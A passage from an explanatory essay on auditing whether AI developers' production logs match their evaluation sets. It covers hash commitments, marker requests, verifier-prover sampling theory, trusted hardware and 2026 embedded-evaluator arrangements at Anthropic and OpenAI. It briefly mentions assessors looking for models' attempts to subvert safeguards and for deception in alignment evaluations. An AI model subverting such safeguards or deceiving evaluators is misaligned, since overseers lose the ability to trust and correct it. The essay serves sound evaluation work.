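The easiest check is to compare record counts with a system built for another purpose. If last week's sampling log contains 1,000,000 requests and the billing system charged customers for 870,000, then about 13% of the log probably didn't come from customers. Totals can match by accident, because a missing region may offset a large batch of test traffic, so the engineer should compare counts by day, region and product version. Billing records don't cover free users, so the logs of the servers that receive requests are a better standard for them.

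Engineers can also have evaluation software and staff accounts label every request they send, so that the sampler can drop those requests. Someone will eventually run a test without the label, so it helps to search the production sample for evaluation items as well. A program can do this without showing anyone the text by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from each record that almost never match for different records. At π = 0.5, about 500 of 1,000 sampled records would match an evaluation item exactly. A few matches may be real user traffic, since some users paste in published test questions.

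Engineers can test for missing traffic by planting markers, which are distinctive requests sent through the ordinary product from each region and app version, and then looking for them in the log. One marker is enough to reveal that a region's records never arrive. If the log loses 2% of requests at random, 150 markers have a 95% chance of revealing the loss, by the 3/p rule. The engineers should remove the markers before computing a fingerprint.

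With signed logs, the server attaches a digital signature to each new record, which shows that the record came from that server and hasn't been changed since. If each record also includes the hash of the previous one, deleting a record breaks the chain. But a valid signature doesn't distinguish a staff test from a customer's request, and requests that the server never logged have no signed record.

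Finally, a second engineer can repeat the draw through another route, for example by taking 300 random requests from the receiving servers and looking each one up in the sampling log. If all 300 are there, the log is probably missing less than 1% of requests. Looking up sampled records in the server logs tests for records that don't belong. The two routes have to be separate, because two database tables filled by the same faulty transfer will agree even if both are wrong.

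### When the developer chooses what outsiders see

These checks rely on people inside the company who want the right answer. An outside evaluator often sees only the records the developer provides, and the developer may prefer a particular result.

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) considered an organisation that publishes some of its past decisions as evidence that it treats people fairly. They concluded that an outsider would find it very hard to tell if the organisation had selected those records to make an unfair system look fair. In experiments on artificial data and two real datasets, the selected records showed little unfairness and still passed as representative, even though the simulated detector had its own independent sample of the true population, which most outsiders don't have.

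The theory covers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the experiments used tables of personal attributes, not conversations. Text contains many more features, so a classifier or a language model might detect something that a test on a table would miss. Even so, if the developer knew the fingerprint and chose the records, a good match is weak evidence that the selection was fair. A developer can also bias the selection without intending to deceive, for example by leaving out conversations that seem atypical. It is safer for the evaluator to control how the sample is drawn than to inspect the sample afterwards.

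### What a few independent records can establish

In 2018, Chiesa and Gur introduced a setting for studying how much a *verifier* can learn about a distribution from an untrusted *prover*. The verifier can draw a few records from the distribution, while the prover knows all of it and may lie. For a production log, the verifier is the outside evaluator and the prover is the developer. A protocol must make the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the prover is honest, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of error rarer.

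The verifier always needs some records that the prover didn't choose. Without them, everything the verifier knows comes from the prover's messages, and a dishonest prover can send the same messages an honest one would send if the claim were true.

The standard example is the claim that a distribution is uniform over k categories. Chiesa and Gur proved that the verifier needs at least about √k records, even with a prover's help. Only one distribution fits this claim, and the verifier already knows it, so the verifier can compute an honest prover's replies and run the protocol alone. The guarantees still hold, because they cover honest provers when the claim is true and all provers when it is false. Run this way, the protocol is an ordinary test of uniformity, which needs about √k records.

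The required sample size comes from counting repeats. Suppose the claimed source spreads traffic evenly over 10,000 categories, and the alternative is that all traffic falls evenly into 5,000 of them, though the verifier doesn't know which. With 50 records, the expected number of pairs in the same category is 0.12 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Usually there are none in either case, so the two samples look alike. With 500 records, the expected numbers are about 12 and 25, and the verifier can tell the samples apart. The required sample size is a modest multiple of 100, the square root of the number of categories.

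The argument with the imaginary prover applies to any claim that production has one fully specified set of shares, such as those of the evaluation set. Developers will often want to prove a claim like this, and even with a prover's help it takes at least as many records as an ordinary test. That number depends mostly on the size of the drift when there are three categories, but with the 20 billion combinations of ProxyDrift's labels, √k alone is about 140,000. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding more provers doesn't help either, because the verifier can imagine all of them.

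### Where a prover's help saves records

A prover is more useful when many distributions fit the claim, because the verifier can't work out the honest replies without knowing which distribution is the true one. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results by Herman and Rothblum for claims that don't depend on the categories' names, such as the entropy of the traffic or the number of categories in use. With k possible categories, estimating these properties without a prover takes nearly k records, while checking a prover's figure takes about √k, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 categories, that means hundreds of records instead of thousands. An evaluator could use such a protocol to check a developer's claim about how varied its traffic is, but not whether the traffic matches a particular evaluation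 set.

Canonne and colleagues found a much larger saving for the opposite claim, that a distribution is *far* from uniform. Their verifier can confirm this with a number of records that doesn't grow with k. They prove a similar result for two provers who each know only their own dataset and want to show that their datasets differ, as when two companies offer complementary data to one buyer.

A simple game shows how this is possible. The evaluator secretly tosses a coin to choose between production and the evaluation set, draws one record from the chosen source, and tells the developer only the record's category. The evaluator withholds the full record because the developer could look it up in its log. The developer then has to name the source. This is the classifier two-sample test with the developer as the classifier, so the best possible score for the office assistant is again 55%, against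 50% with no drift. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 600 rounds for 80% power at the 5% level, however many categories there are.

A good score proves that production and the evaluation set differ, but a score near 50% doesn't prove that they match, since a developer who wants to hide drift can guess at random. An outsider can therefore confirm with little effort a developer's admission that its evaluation set is out of date, but not its claim that the set still matches.

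Many developers would refuse to take part if doing so exposed their data. According to Canonne and colleagues, existing protocols let the verifier learn how many categories occur at each frequency. Their protocol for non-uniformity is *zero-knowledge*, meaning the verifier learns almost nothing except that the claim is true.

### Protecting the verifier's own records

The evaluator's records may be sensitive too, for example if volunteers donated their conversations. Du and colleagues therefore require the whole exchange with the prover to satisfy differential privacy. If the verifier sends only random bits, only its final verdict can leak information about its records. A general method protects the verdict and multiplies the number of records needed by at most 1/ε.

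A drawback of the protocols that need only about √k records is that their messages depend on the verifier's sample. For the same claims, the best known protocol with random messages needs about k^(2/3) records, which for 10,000 categories is roughly 460 instead of 100. Du and colleagues prove that sample-dependent messages give no advantage in protocols with one message each way if privacy is very strict, meaning an ε of at most about 1/√s for a sample of s records, or 0.05 for 400 records. The messages do help once ε exceeds about log s, which is 6 for 400 records. Google's Recorder app uses an ε of 1, which lies between these limits, where neither result applies. All these figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the required sample grows, not how many records a real audit would need. Du and colleagues have also withdrawn some claims about private interactive arguments from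 an earlier version of the paper because of an error.

An evaluator with better access to the log could need far fewer records. Du and colleagues mention recent work in which the verifier can ask for a random record from any group of categories it names. With a prover's help, the number of records needed then grows only as a power of log k. Someone inside the company might have this kind of access, since it only requires database queries, such as one for a random legal request. The record returned must still be random, so it still matters who controls the draw.

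### Committing to the log before the draw

The theory assumes that the verifier gets a few trustworthy records from somewhere. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a small number could come from a secure commitment that the prover makes beforehand. For a production log, this could work as follows:

1. At the end of each day, the developer computes a hash of every record, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that final hash with the number of records. It adds a secret random number to each record first, so that nobody can test guesses about short requests.
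2. The evaluator then picks random positions in the log.
3. The developer reveals the records at those positions. With each one it supplies the few hashes that connect it to the published one, about 20 for a log of a million records.
4. The evaluator recomputes the final hash from each record. If the developer has changed a record, the result won't match.

The order matters because it makes the developer commit to the log before knowing which records the evaluator will pick. With 1,000 records, the evaluator can estimate a share of 30% to within about 3 points. The developer may refuse to reveal some records for legal reasons, and the evaluator should count these as unknown, like any other excluded traffic.

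A commitment doesn't prove that the log was complete or genuine to begin with. The evaluator can test for completeness by sending marker requests as an ordinary customer, then asking for proof that they are in the committed log. If the developer had dropped 10% of requests at random, 30 markers would all be present only 4% of the time. Markers are less useful against selective deletion, because a developer who removed only complaints would leave polite test questions in the log.

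Real users' requests would be a better check. Researchers already collect conversations independently of the companies; MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from seven earlier datasets. Like WildChat, such collections differ from any one product's traffic, but volunteers for this check don't have to be typical users. If 300 recent requests that volunteers saved themselves all appear in the committed log, the developer has probably omitted less than 1% of requests like theirs.

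Trusted hardware could keep the records private during the audit. The sampler and classifier would run in a sealed part of a processor, as in Google's system for Recorder, and the hardware would sign a statement identifying the program it ran. The evaluator would receive category labels for randomly chosen records without seeing any text. If the chip is secure, the audit would show that the agreed program processed the committed records. It would not show that the records are real requests, because the program would also classify invented ones.

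### What embedded evaluators can see

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the same three exceptions to what staff may share with the team. Under these terms, METR can't draw its own sample of customers' requests. Neither outlet reports whether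 "customer data" also includes summaries such as category counts.

This is still a big improvement on METR's earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can look for errors in the reasoning but can't check how the company drew its samples. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the new terms, although it can require narrow redactions.

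METR has obtained some production data from Anthropic by a different route. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which METR and teams at Stanford and Oxford each chose questions to ask about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai and METR's from Claude Code. According to the appendix, all three covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans, excluding Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample was also limited to users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis tool and reviewed every cluster before sharing the results.

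The outside teams could choose the questions but not the records. Anthropic has published the aggregate data, so others can check the teams' conclusions, but a mistake in the original sampling would affect every figure. The risk of deliberate selection seems low in a study of how people use Claude. It would matter more if the company offered the same kind of sample as evidence that its safety tests match real use.

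OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that METR will sample transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo will look for attempts to subvert safeguards in training, testing and internal use. None of these terms mentions logs of users' conversations, and OpenAI says that the first assessments concern models during training and internal use. The assessors can therefore examine evaluation data but apparently not the production traffic to compare it with.

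Transluce's task comes closest to the question of whether an evaluation set is representative. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception. Transluce's staff will be able to read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The announcement doesn't say who selects those transcripts, so the problem that Fukuchi and colleagues studied could arise here too. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish a list of its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, so readers will at least be able to see whether it asked for production samples.

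Critics have focused on other limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and selects which staff its assessors may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and adds that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. These limits also affect provenance checks, because the engineer who knows that the "production" table contains test runs may not be among the staff OpenAI selected.

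### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance contains little about access to samples. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. They propose a common way to describe the types and levels of access. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have.

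CNA reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

A standard for production samples could require the developer only to publish a hash and record count for each day's log, and to supply category labels for 1,000 records that the evaluator picks at random. The developer could supply the labels from sealed hardware, so nobody outside the company would read a customer's request. For a product like the office assistant, this information would be enough to detect a distance of 0.10 between the evaluation set and the committed log. Planted or donated requests could then test whether the log is complete.
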